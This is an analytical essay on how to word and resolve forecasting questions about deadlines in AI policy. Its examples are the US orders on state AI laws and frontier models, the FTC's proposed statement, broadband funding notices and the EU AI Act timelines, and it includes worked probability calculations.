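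A high-profile mandate with named officials, a public list of deadlines and someone outside government checking it therefore deserves a higher starting estimate than an obscure one. It is less clear that the estimate should also be higher for the later stages, where an agency has to act on the document it has published. M-26-04 will provide a test. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. A question about agencies' conduct under the memorandum has to resolve before 11 December 2027 or state what happens if the rules expire first.

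## The 2025 order against state AI laws: late, partial and misreported deliverables

On 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued its late memorandum on "unbiased" AI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws. Because a president cannot strike down state laws by executive order, the order tells the Justice Department to sue states, attaches conditions to federal grants, and asks regulators for federal rules that would override, or preempt, conflicting state laws. It required agencies to publish three documents within 90 days, by 11 March 2026, and they missed all three deadlines. Two of the documents later appeared in a narrower or less final form than the President had ordered.

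### What each agency had to do

The order's official text (Federal Register, 2025) contains seven tasks. The table gives each task's operative verb and latest known status.

| Section | Who | Task, with the order's verb | Due | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | "establish" a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 Jan 2026 | In place by April |
| 4 | Commerce Department | "publish" an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 Mar 2026 | Outstanding on 24 April, unclear since |
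| 5(a) | Commerce Department | "issue" a notice tying broadband money to those laws | 11 Mar 2026 | Notice on part of the money, 3 September |
| 5(b) | All agencies | "assess" their grant programmes for similar conditions | No date | Nothing public required |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | "initiate a proceeding" on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | Depends on section 4 |
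| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | "issue" a policy statement on AI and deceptive conduct | 11 Mar 2026 | Proposed statement, 1 July |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | "prepare" a legislative recommendation | No date | Released in March |

The order does not define "publish" or "issue", or specify where the documents should appear. It does require some content. The broadband notice "must provide" that states with onerous laws are ineligible for certain funds, and the FTC's statement "must explain" when the federal ban on deceptive business conduct preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. An agency could therefore meet its deadline with a document that lacked the required content. The advisers only had to "prepare" a recommendation, and agencies could "assess" their grants without telling anyone. The problem of deliverables that outsiders cannot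 see is larger in the 2026 order on frontier models.

### Six weeks late, then sixteen

On 24 April, 44 days after the deadline, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of the three documents. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. The FTC's director of public affairs, Joseph Simonson, wrote that the policy statement would "come out very soon". Commerce did not respond.

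OMB's record since 2019 would have suggested a 33% chance that each document would arrive on time and a 62% chance that it would arrive within 30 days of the deadline. None arrived within 30 days, so the 62% forecast would have earned a poor Brier score of 0.38 on each of the three. One explanation is that OMB's memoranda mostly tell agencies how to manage themselves, whereas these documents had to survive lawsuits from states. Axios made a similar point, that agencies had to devise novel policies that would stand up in court. Documents that a well-funded opponent is likely to challenge probably belong in their own reference class, with a lower rate of timely delivery.

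On 1 July, 68 days after Simonson's "very soon" and 112 days after the deadline, the FTC (2026) announced a *proposed* policy statement, which the commissioners had approved for comment by 2 votes to 0. The public had until 31 July to respond. Under the proposal, a company that steers its AI system towards undisclosed ideological goals may be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described the comments as input for "a final policy". The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), called it a "curious step" to seek comments on a policy statement, normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Forecasters therefore had little reason to expect this extra stage before a final text.

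The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even at the pace of OMB's quicker draft, which became final in about five months, it would not have finished until late November.

### Four versions of one question

Suppose a platform had opened a question on the FTC's statement when the President signed the order. The table shows how four wordings of it would resolve at three deadlines.

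| Will the FTC … | By 11 March 2026 | By 3 July 2026 | By 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue a policy statement on AI and deceptive conduct? | No | Disputed, probably No | Disputed, probably No |
| publish a policy statement on AI and deceptive conduct? | No | Disputed | Disputed, probably Yes |
| publish a final version of the statement? | No | No | No, as far as is known |
| publish a version explaining when federal law preempts state laws? | No | Disputed | Disputed, probably Yes |

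The President's order uses the verb "issue", so a question writer who copied the order would have used it too. The law blog Inside Privacy, in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), wrote that the FTC "issued a proposed policy statement" on 1 July. Forecasters could cite "issued" to argue for Yes or "proposed" to argue for No. The case for No is better, because the chairman treated the final policy as still to come. But the question does not exclude drafts, so a resolver could reasonably choose Yes.

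The word "publish" adds a dispute about the date. BCLP dated publication to 1 July, when the FTC released the text, but the FTC wrote in its announcement that day that the statement "will be published in the Federal Register", the government's daily journal. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the notice became available for public inspection there on 6 July. Formal publication followed on 7 July. With a deadline of 3 July, the answer depends on whether posting the text on a website counts as publication. With a December deadline, the date no longer matters, and the remaining dispute is whether a proposal is a policy statement. Yes is more plausible with "publish" than with "issue", because people often speak of publishing a draft.

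Only the "final version" wording gives every resolver the same answer at all three dates, but the No for December is harder to prove than the others. The Federal Register labels the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) "Proposed policy statement; request for comments". That label would stay the same after the FTC adopted a final text, which would appear as a separate document, so a resolver has to search for a new document. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) can help because it gives separate dates for the announcement, the start of the consultation and its close on 31 July, but a resolver would still have to check that the tracker was up to date.

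A draft is enough to satisfy the wording about preemption, which requires only "a version", but a resolver must still judge the draft's content. The FTC's announcement quotes the proposal as describing Colorado's AI law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That comes close to restating the general legal rule, and a strict resolver might want to know when such a conflict arises. A passage that Compliance Alliance reprinted in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes this harder to determine, because it says a company may be able to avoid deceiving customers by telling them truthfully what its model is meant to do. A company that can comply with both Colorado's law and federal law this way may face no conflict.

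The Colorado law, which the President had objected to by name in December, also changed while the FTC was working. By 13 July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the regulations as already repealed, while the FTC's text refers to Colorado's "recently revised" Act. A question on whether federal agencies will find "the Colorado AI Act" preempted would need to identify the version by bill number or date.

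A clearer question would be "Will the FTC adopt a final policy statement on how section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI systems before 1 January 2028, Eastern Time?" It would resolve Yes if the Federal Register or the FTC's website carried a statement that the commissioners had adopted by vote and had not labelled as proposed. A second question could ask whether the adopted text describes at least one named state law as wholly or partly preempted. Neither question requires the resolver to judge how good the explanation is.

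### A notice about a different part of the money

The broadband task went wrong in another way. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme pays states to connect homes and businesses to fast internet, and it had about $21 billion unspent. The President wanted states with onerous AI laws to lose access to "non-deployment funds", the money for purposes other than building networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had to carry this out.

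On 6 March the NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, announced that the guidance would miss the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). She said the agency was taking more time to review the comments, 188 of them written. In late June Roth told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

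On 3 September the NTIA released a policy notice about deployment, announcing a new round of bids to serve places that still lacked broadband (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). StateScoop said the notice did not settle how states could spend the non-deployment money, which is the part the AI condition applies to. The next day the agency said that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). On 30 September, 203 days after the deadline, six senators from both parties were still pressing for guidance on the non-deployment money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

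The question "Will the NTIA issue a policy notice on the remaining BEAD funds by 30 September 2026?" therefore resolves Yes, but it would have resolved No if it had asked for guidance on non-deployment funds. Someone who wrote the broader question in December 2025 might not have seen the difference, because the order describes a single notice covering the remaining funds. Writers can guard against this by specifying the required content in the criteria, in this case that the notice must state whether a state's AI laws affect its eligibility for non-deployment funds.

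### Chained deadlines

The FCC must open its proceeding "within 90 days of the publication of the identification" of onerous laws, so it has no deadline until Commerce publishes its list. If Commerce had published on its own deadline, the FCC would have had until 9 June 2026. If Commerce were to publish on 15 December 2026, the FCC would have until 15 March 2027.

A question writer who calculates the FCC's deadline on signing day gets 9 June and may ask, "Will the FCC open its proceeding on time, by 9 June 2026?" Without the Commerce list, this question resolves No on that date, even though the FCC has broken no instruction. A question that asks only whether the FCC will act "by its deadline" may never resolve without the list.

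The simplest fix is a fixed deadline that does not depend on Commerce, as in "Will the FCC open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models before 1 January 2028?" Forecasters then have to estimate what both agencies will do. If a forecaster gives Commerce a 30% chance of publishing its list by the end of September 2027, and the FCC a 60% chance of acting within 90 days of publication, the chance of both is 18%. The forecast should be a little higher, because the FCC could open a proceeding without waiting for Commerce or act on a list published later in the autumn.

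Measuring the FCC's own reliability requires a conditional question instead: will the FCC act within 90 days if Commerce publishes by a stated date? That way, delay at Commerce doesn't count against the FCC. A writer should also ask directly about the Commerce evaluation, since the other answers depend on it.

The broadband notice also depends on the evaluation, though less obviously. Both were due on the same day, but the notice has to exclude states with laws "identified pursuant to section 4", and Commerce could hardly do that before it had listed those laws. The two failures are therefore related. If each of the three documents had a 67% chance of being late and the delays were independent, all three would be late 30% of the time. A shared bottleneck makes that more likely, and a forecaster who sees one of the linked documents run late should lower the probability that the other will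 be on time.

### A completion that did not happen

Anyone searching for the Commerce evaluation could have found AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026), which reports that Commerce published it on the day it was due and identified four laws as onerous: Colorado's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and two California transparency laws. The page also reports that the FTC issued its policy statement that day.

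Six weeks later Axios found neither document. The wiki was clearly wrong about the FTC statement, because the FTC's spokesman was still promising it in April and the agency released only a proposal in July. The evidence on the Commerce evaluation is a little weaker, since Commerce did not answer Axios' questions. But the wiki gave both documents the same date, so its error about the first leaves little reason to trust it on the second. Whoever compiled the entry may have written up the order's requirements and due date as events that had happened.

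The error would also have affected later deadlines. A resolver who accepted the wiki's date would have counted the FCC's deadline from 11 March and marked the FCC as overdue from 10 June.

The wiki's numbered citations add little support, because the digest's reference list contains only the wiki's own articles. One of these, AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), repeats the digest's wording, so the two pages amount to one source. Detailed accounts can also be unreliable. A marketing blog by Digital Applied (2026) gives a dated timeline of the FTC's preparations, including a working group and 4,200 public submissions, but it gets the order's number wrong and names Melissa Holyoak as the FTC's chair, while the FTC's own announcement names Ferguson.

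A question that asks whether an agency has published something should resolve on the document itself, found on the agency's website or in the Federal Register. A news report or wiki can help the resolver find the document, but should not be enough for a Yes without it. Criteria that accept "credible reports" of publication are risky because a summary can be wrong and other summaries can copy the error. A No is harder to establish, because no document exists to prove it. The question writer can make this easier by listing the places where publication would count and having the resolver check them on a set day, with a statement from the responsible agency as the fallback. Axios' article would be good supporting evidence for a No on 24 April, since its reporters had asked the agencies, but it cannot show whether the documents are still unpublished in December.

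### Partial delivery

The White House did release the legislative recommendation in March. Axios described it as a four-page starting point for Congress, closer to a list of priorities than a detailed plan. In the two orders from Trump's first term, tasks with deadlines had fared better than those without, but here the recommendation, which had no deadline, was finished while all the documents due on 11 March were late. It was also the easiest document to produce, because two advisers could write it without public comment or any risk of a lawsuit.

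"Will the Trump administration implement Executive Order 14365 by the end of 2026?" therefore has no clear answer. If every task must be complete, No is almost certain from the start, and forecasters learn little from the question. If any completed task were enough, the answer would have been Yes within months. Counting the completed tasks is more informative, but the count depends on what qualifies. Five tasks remain after excluding the grant reviews, which outsiders can't see, and the FCC proceeding, which may have no deadline yet. If Commerce has still not published its evaluation, counting only final and complete deliverables gives 2 of 5, the task force and the recommendation. Also accepting the FTC's proposal and the September broadband notice gives 4 of 5.

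A question about the whole order should list the tasks it counts, state whether drafts and partial documents qualify, and resolve to a number instead of Yes or No. Separate questions on each task are better, because a count gives a four-page recommendation the same weight as the evaluation the FCC is waiting for.

Even a full count would not show whether the order had restrained the states. In June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the President had warned them not to. In December a technology trade association still described state regulation as expanding (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). A question closer to the order's purpose would be whether a federal court will block enforcement of a state AI law before 1 January 2028,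 in a case that the Justice Department's task force brought or joined. Public court records could resolve that question by a fixed date, and the answer would not depend on what any agency calls its document.

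## The 2026 frontier model order: a deliverable nobody outside can see

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework through which AI developers could show the government their most capable models before release. A White House official later told reporters that the agencies had finished on time. The framework's text is not public, and the order did not require agencies to publish it, so a forecasting question about this deadline has to rely on indirect evidence.

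### Which tasks leave a trace

The tasks in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) differ a lot in how much an outsider could ever see. The table lists the tasks with dates.

| Section | Who | Task, with the order's verb | Due | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | National security and military bodies | "prioritize" the cyber defence of their systems | 2 Jul | None required |
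| 2(c) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | "release" directives and guidance | 2 Jul | Directive of 10 June |
| 2(d) | Treasury | "form" an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 Jul | Announcement of 14 July |
| 2(e) | OMB | "determine" whether grant programmes have relevant money | 2 Jul | None required |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | "expand" hiring routes for cyber specialists | 1 Aug | None required |
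| 3(a) | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | "develop and maintain" a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | 1 Aug | Classified |
| 3(b) | The same three | "design" the voluntary framework | 1 Aug | An official's statement of 3 August |

"Release" is the only verb in the table that requires anything public, and CISA acted on it early. Eight days after the order, CISA (2026) issued a binding directive telling civilian agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and leave lower-risk ones for later. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the agency linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the speed of attacks. CISA probably started writing it before the President signed the order, since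 eight days is a short time to write binding rules. The order also called for bigger federal programmes for AI-enabled defence and wider access to security tools for bodies such as rural hospitals. This directive mainly serves the first aim, but a question about whether CISA would release "a directive" by 2 July still resolves Yes.

The clearinghouse, where companies and agencies pool reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs, is harder to date. The law firm Steptoe, in *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, wrote that it "finally took shape" on 14 July, 12 days late. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, that day and wrote that it had "already begun" to take in vulnerabilities, so Treasury may have formed it some days earlier, possibly before the deadline. The question "Will Treasury form the clearinghouse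 by 2 July?" therefore has no clear answer, whereas "Will the White House announce the clearinghouse by 2 July?" clearly resolves to No.

### The August deadline

1 August was a Saturday. On the following Monday, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not disclose its contents, its readers or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official also said that the White House did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave the same account, also citing an official. Both reports may well rely on the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

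On Tuesday White House staff went through the framework with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. Anyone who doubted that the framework was "complete" could have cited two other reports from that week. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described a framework that the White House had "been working on". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration might extend it to open models, which anyone can download, and that its "evolving nature" was one reason given for secrecy. Neither report contradicts the official, because officials can finish a first version and still expect to revise it.

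The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the text covered. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The government's first release in September ran to 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that almost nothing in them was readable. On 30 October the government refused to hand over the key documents, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

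The refusal came with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. This is the best public evidence that the agencies met the deadline, and it emerged 90 days after that deadline. It isn't conclusive, because the date on a file proves only that a version existed. The index describes another record, a text of an executive order from May, as a draft, and Bot Mutiny reports no such label on the framework, which gives some support to the official's account. One of the exemptions the government claimed for the framework can protect officials' deliberations before a decision, but it also covers legal advice and presidential communications, so it is only weak evidence that the framework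 was unfinished.

### Three questions about one event

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agencies finish the framework by 1 August 2026? | Probably Yes | An official's word in August and a document date in October |
| Will a White House official say by 15 August that they finished it on time? | Yes | Axios, 3 August |
| Will the government publish the framework by 1 December 2026? | No, as far as is known | No published text |

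Most people would want the first question answered, but the answer depends on when the resolver looks and what counts as proof. On 3 August, a resolver using Stanford HAI's old standard would have had to mark the framework unverified, because only the White House had vouched for it. By November, the same resolver also had a document date and could reasonably have said Yes. The exact wording of the deadline matters too. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) reports that the White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August. If that date is used, "before 1 August" resolves No, whereas the date in the index supports Yes.

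Official statements can settle the second question quickly, but it still needs careful criteria. The official spoke two days after the deadline, so a question requiring the statement "by 1 August" would have resolved No. So would one requiring an on-the-record statement, because the official was unnamed. Metaculus' warning about questions that depend on particular words also applies here. The writer should list acceptable equivalents for "complete", such as "finished" and "finalized", and decide in advance whether "largely complete" counts.

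The deeper problem is that the administration is judging its own compliance, as the Biden White House did with its 90-day targets. Officials don't always claim success. In April, none did so for the overdue documents on state AI laws, but those documents were meant to be public, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. A false claim is probably more likely when the deliverable is secret.

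### The arithmetic of imperfect observation

A forecaster can separate the chance that a task is done from the chance that a question about it resolves Yes:

P(Yes) = P(done) × P(it shows, if done) + P(not done) × P(false Yes, if not done)

The table applies this to three ways of resolving a question about the framework. All the inputs are invented for illustration, including the 60% chance that the agencies finish on time.

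| The question resolves on | Shows, if done | False Yes, if not done | Chance of Yes | Chance it was done, after a Yes | Chance it was done, after a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect inspection | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| An official's statement | 85% | 25% | 61% | 84% | 23% |
| Publication | 10% | 0% | 6% | 100% | 57% |

The probability of the official's statement is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.61, and the probability of publication is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. If nothing is published, a forecaster who put 60% on publication because they believed the agencies would probably finish gets a Brier score of 0.36, while one who did the multiplication and put 6% on it gets 0.004.

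The last two columns show how much a question's resolution tells us about whether the agencies finished the task. If the government publishes nothing, the chance that they finished falls only from 60% to 57%, because it was likely to publish nothing either way. Counting every unpublished deliverable as a failure will badly underestimate how often agencies finish secret work, while counting every official claim as a success will overestimate it by a smaller amount.

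In this example, the chance of a Yes is 61% if the question resolves on the official's statement and 60% if it resolves on a perfect inspection. The two are close only because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel out. If the chance of finishing on time were 20%, the chance of a Yes based on the official's statement would be 0.17 + 0.20 = 37%, nearly double. If the chance of finishing on time were 90%, the chance of a Yes would be 79%.

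The formula can also be used to work out the chance of completion implied by a forecast, by subtracting the false-Yes rate from the forecast and dividing by the gap between the two rates. With the rates above, a 55% forecast that officials will claim success implies a (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ (0.85 − 0.25) = 50% chance that the task is completed. The calculation breaks down when the gap is small. If officials would claim success whatever happened, the two rates are equal and the forecast contains no information about the task. Forecasts of publication have a similar weakness because they depend on the share of completed texts that agencies publish. A 6% forecast implies a 60% chance of completion if agencies publish a tenth of such texts, but only 30% if they publish a fifth, and nobody knows the true share that precisely. The 0% rate for false reports of publication is also too low, since the wiki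 invented two publications in March.

### Stand-ins for the missing text

Developers have read the framework, but their statements about access arrangements can't show that it was finished, because the government was controlling access before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to the worldwide suspension of two models until the end of the month (Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026)). Later in June OpenAI limited new models to "trusted partners" at the government's request (Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026)). The October index includes 28 records in which AI labs were told which partners could have early access to a covered model, and the first is dated 25 June, 37 days before the deadline. A resolver who took any such arrangement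 as proof of a finished framework would have said Yes while agencies were still collecting comments on a draft. Companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and they choose what to disclose, as they do with their own promises that only insiders can check, such as Anthropic's 2026 training delay.

The government can remove formal agreements from public view, even though their signatures and dates make them look like firmer evidence. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, announced new agreements with developers around the time of the order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the Center's staff soon had to take the announcement down (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). A question that relies on a government web page should therefore accept an archived copy. An agreement with the Center would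 be poor evidence for this framework anyway, because the President's order does not mention the Center.

An audit like GAO's check of Biden's order would be better than either. But auditors choose their own subjects and may report long after a question closes, and they might have to keep findings on classified benchmarks out of a public report.

Leaks are faster, and within three days of the deadline, people briefed on the meetings had described the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and calls for limited staff access and detailed logs during the 30-day government review. Given this much detail, a nearly complete text probably existed, but people who see a text in a meeting may not know whether it is final. Leaks also depend on journalists'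 interest, so a less newsworthy deliverable might never leak. Even though this framework attracted plenty of interest, Axios could describe the benchmarking process only as classified.

Records requests produce dated official evidence, but only after months and a lawsuit. Three weeks after Protect Democracy's request, no agency had produced any records. The eventual index confirmed a title, a date and a length, but not which companies take part or what they must do. It also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so a resolver cannot tell whether the terms don't exist or the search missed them.

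Most of these sources take time, so a later resolution date helps. Suppose, again for illustration, that within a year there is a 50% chance that leaks, audits or lawsuits would confirm a finished framework, and a 5% chance that they would wrongly confirm an unfinished one. If we start from the same 60% chance that the agencies finished, the chance of a Yes is 32%, compared with 6% for official publication, and a No lowers the chance that they finished to 44%.

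The writer must also decide how the question resolves if nothing emerges. As with revoked orders, resolving No is better than annulling, in this case because there is rarely proof that a secret document was never finished. The headline must then make clear that the question is about evidence. For example, "Will the framework required by Executive Order 14409 become public before 1 January 2028?" could resolve Yes on a copy released by an agency, a court, Congress or a news organisation. The definition of a covered frontier model would have to be readable, and either the government or two established outlets would have to confirm that the copy is genuine. A No would mean only that the framework had not become public.

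## The EU AI Act's moving deadlines

The European Union (EU) makes most of its law in public, and each step of a regulation leaves a dated document. A resolver therefore rarely has to infer whether something happened, as they do with the secret US framework. Questions about the EU AI Act, which sets rules for AI in all member states, are still hard to write. The Act became law in stages, so a word like "pass" could reasonably refer to any of several dates, and lawmakers can change a deadline before it arrives. In July 2026, they postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties six days before companies would have had to meet them.

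### What "pass" can mean

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then had to agree on a single text. Parliament first adopts a mandate, its opening position for the negotiations. After the negotiators reach a deal, Parliament and the Council each vote on the final text, their presidents sign it, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The regulation enters into force soon afterwards, but most of its duties start later.

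Reed Smith's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives the dates of the final votes, and WilmerHale's *European Union AI Act Published in the Official Journal* (2024) gives the dates of publication and application. For each stage, the table shows how the question "Will the EU pass the AI Act before 1 June 2024?" would resolve if "pass" meant reaching that stage.

| Stage | Date | Answer if "pass" means this stage |
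|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its mandate | 14 June 2023 | Yes |
| Parliament approves the final text | 13 March 2024 | Yes |
| The Council adopts the text | 21 May 2024 | Yes |
| The presidents sign | 13 June 2024 | No |
| The Official Journal publishes the Act | 12 July 2024 | No |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | No |
| The first rules apply | 2 February 2025 | No |
| The Act generally applies | 2 August 2026 | No |

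The Council's vote is probably the best reading, because no institution could reject the text after it. A mandate is the weakest, since the final text can differ a lot from it. But Parliament's final vote came 141 days before entry into force, so a writer who means a stage in between has to name it.

### Forecasts of the Act's passage

Forecasters estimated several of these stages in advance.

| Question | Platform | Forecasters | Last forecast | Outcome |
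|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Parliament endorse a mandate before 16 June 2023? | Metaculus | 33 | 62% | Yes |
| When will the EU pass the Act? | Metaculus | 55 | 30 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 |
| Will the Official Journal publish the Act before 25 May 2024? | Good Judgment Open | 40 | 16% | No |
| Will the Act regulate foundation models? | Metaculus | 92 | 99% | Yes |

Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) depended on a single vote by a set date. It opened on 3 June, 11 days before the vote, and its 62% forecast had a Brier score of 0.14. Parliament publishes its agenda in advance, so forecasters could probably have given the vote a higher probability.

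Metaculus user PhilippSchoenegger (2021) posed the question *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*. Metaculus resolved it to the date of the Council's vote, and the crowd's forecast was nine days late. That is less impressive than it looks for a question that opened in December 2021, because forecasters could keep updating, and after March 2024 the Council's vote was the main step left. The error also depends on which stage counts as passing, since the same forecast would have been 43 days early for publication and 78 days late for Parliament's final vote.

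Metaculus resolved a related question, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023), on 12 July 2024, the day the Act was published and 52 days after the Council fixed the text. The delay did not affect the answer, but the meaning of "implement" could have. The duties for these models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, only began to apply in August 2025, so if "implement" had meant "apply", July 2024 would have been too early for a Yes.

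Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) shows that one verb can change how a question resolves. It resolved No because the Official Journal published the Act 48 days after the question's deadline. The Council had adopted the Act four days before the deadline, so "Will the Council adopt the Act before 25 May 2024?" would have resolved Yes. The crowd scored well, with a Brier score of 0.03, but 16% was still too high with four days left and no publication date announced. Only 40 people took part, about a quarter of the platform's average, and some may not have returned to update their forecasts.

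### Questions about what the Commission would do next

Once the Act was law, forecasting platforms began to ask about the work of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission’s AI Office publish a revised draft* drew 114 forecasters and resolved No. It concerned the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act. The code went through three published drafts before the final version, so the No can only apply to the period the question covered. Because the headline has no dates, a reader who saw only the headline and the result could wrongly conclude that nobody ever revised the code.

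Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) concerned models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable models, whose developers have extra duties. Forecasting was open on 18 and 19 November 2025, and the question covered the period to the end of the year. The 85 forecasters, some of them bots, put the chance of a designation at 35%. That seems high, because no deadline required the Commission to designate a model in those six weeks.

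The word "designate" may have raised the forecast. The Act presumes that a model falls into the category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A company can therefore have the extra duties without any designation. A forecaster who took "designate" to mean "accept that some model qualifies" would have given a much higher probability than one who expected a formal decision. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, so the question "Will the Commission's published list contain at least one model on 31 December 2025?" would have been less ambiguous and quick to check.

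A question on enforcement, which the site Mantic copied from the prediction market Manifold, has more careful criteria. It resolves Yes if the AI Office or a national authority publicly announces a formal enforcement action under the Act against the developer of a model with systemic risk, whatever the outcome of that action. Formal investigations, formal requests for information, notices of non-compliance, fines and binding orders all count. Informal guidance, warnings without legal force and voluntary commitments do not. The market stood at 63%.

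These criteria leave little to dispute, but they are easy to meet. Readers may take "enforcement action" to mean a fine, but a formal letter with a list of questions is enough for a Yes. The letter must also be public, so, as with the secret US framework, the forecast combines the chance that the Office acts with the chance that it discloses the action.

### Due dates and actual dates

The Act and the Commission's own requests set dates for the documents that companies need in order to comply.

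| Deliverable | Due | What appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Final code, 10 July 2025 | 69 days |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft, 19 May 2026 | 106 days for the draft, over 300 for the final text |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One standard, October 2026 | About 18 months from the original date |
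| Code on labelling AI-generated content | No date in the Act | Final code, 10 June 2026 | None |

The Act sets the due date for the general-purpose code, as *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code was two months overdue on 4 July 2025, when Profit published *EU delays AI code of practice rollout to end of 2025* (2025). The headline suggested a wait of several more months, but according to the article, the code might not take effect until the end of the year, while the Commission aimed to present it within days. The Commission presented it on 10 July.

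A question open that week might have asked whether the Commission would publish the code by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. A forecaster who read only the headline would have cut the probability sharply, while one who read the article should have raised it. When it published the code, the European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that it had "received" the final version, and that companies could use the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and member states had endorsed it. A question about whether the code would be "ready" by August could have meant received, published or endorsed.

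The high-risk guidelines explain to companies whether their systems fall under the Act's strictest rules short of a ban. Article 6(5) required the Commission to provide them "no later than 2 February 2026", as quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* (2026). A senior official signalled a delay a week before the deadline. According to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty*, officials in early February expected to have a revised draft later that month and perhaps to adopt the final text in spring. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that the Commission then postponed the guidelines again.

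The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, 80 days after the end of February, with a consultation until 23 June. The guidelines give examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk, as Article 6(5) requires. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidelines as a draft after lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules. Officials' informal dates were as unreliable here as the US Federal Trade Commission's "very soon", and forecasters should give them little weight unless a text already exists.

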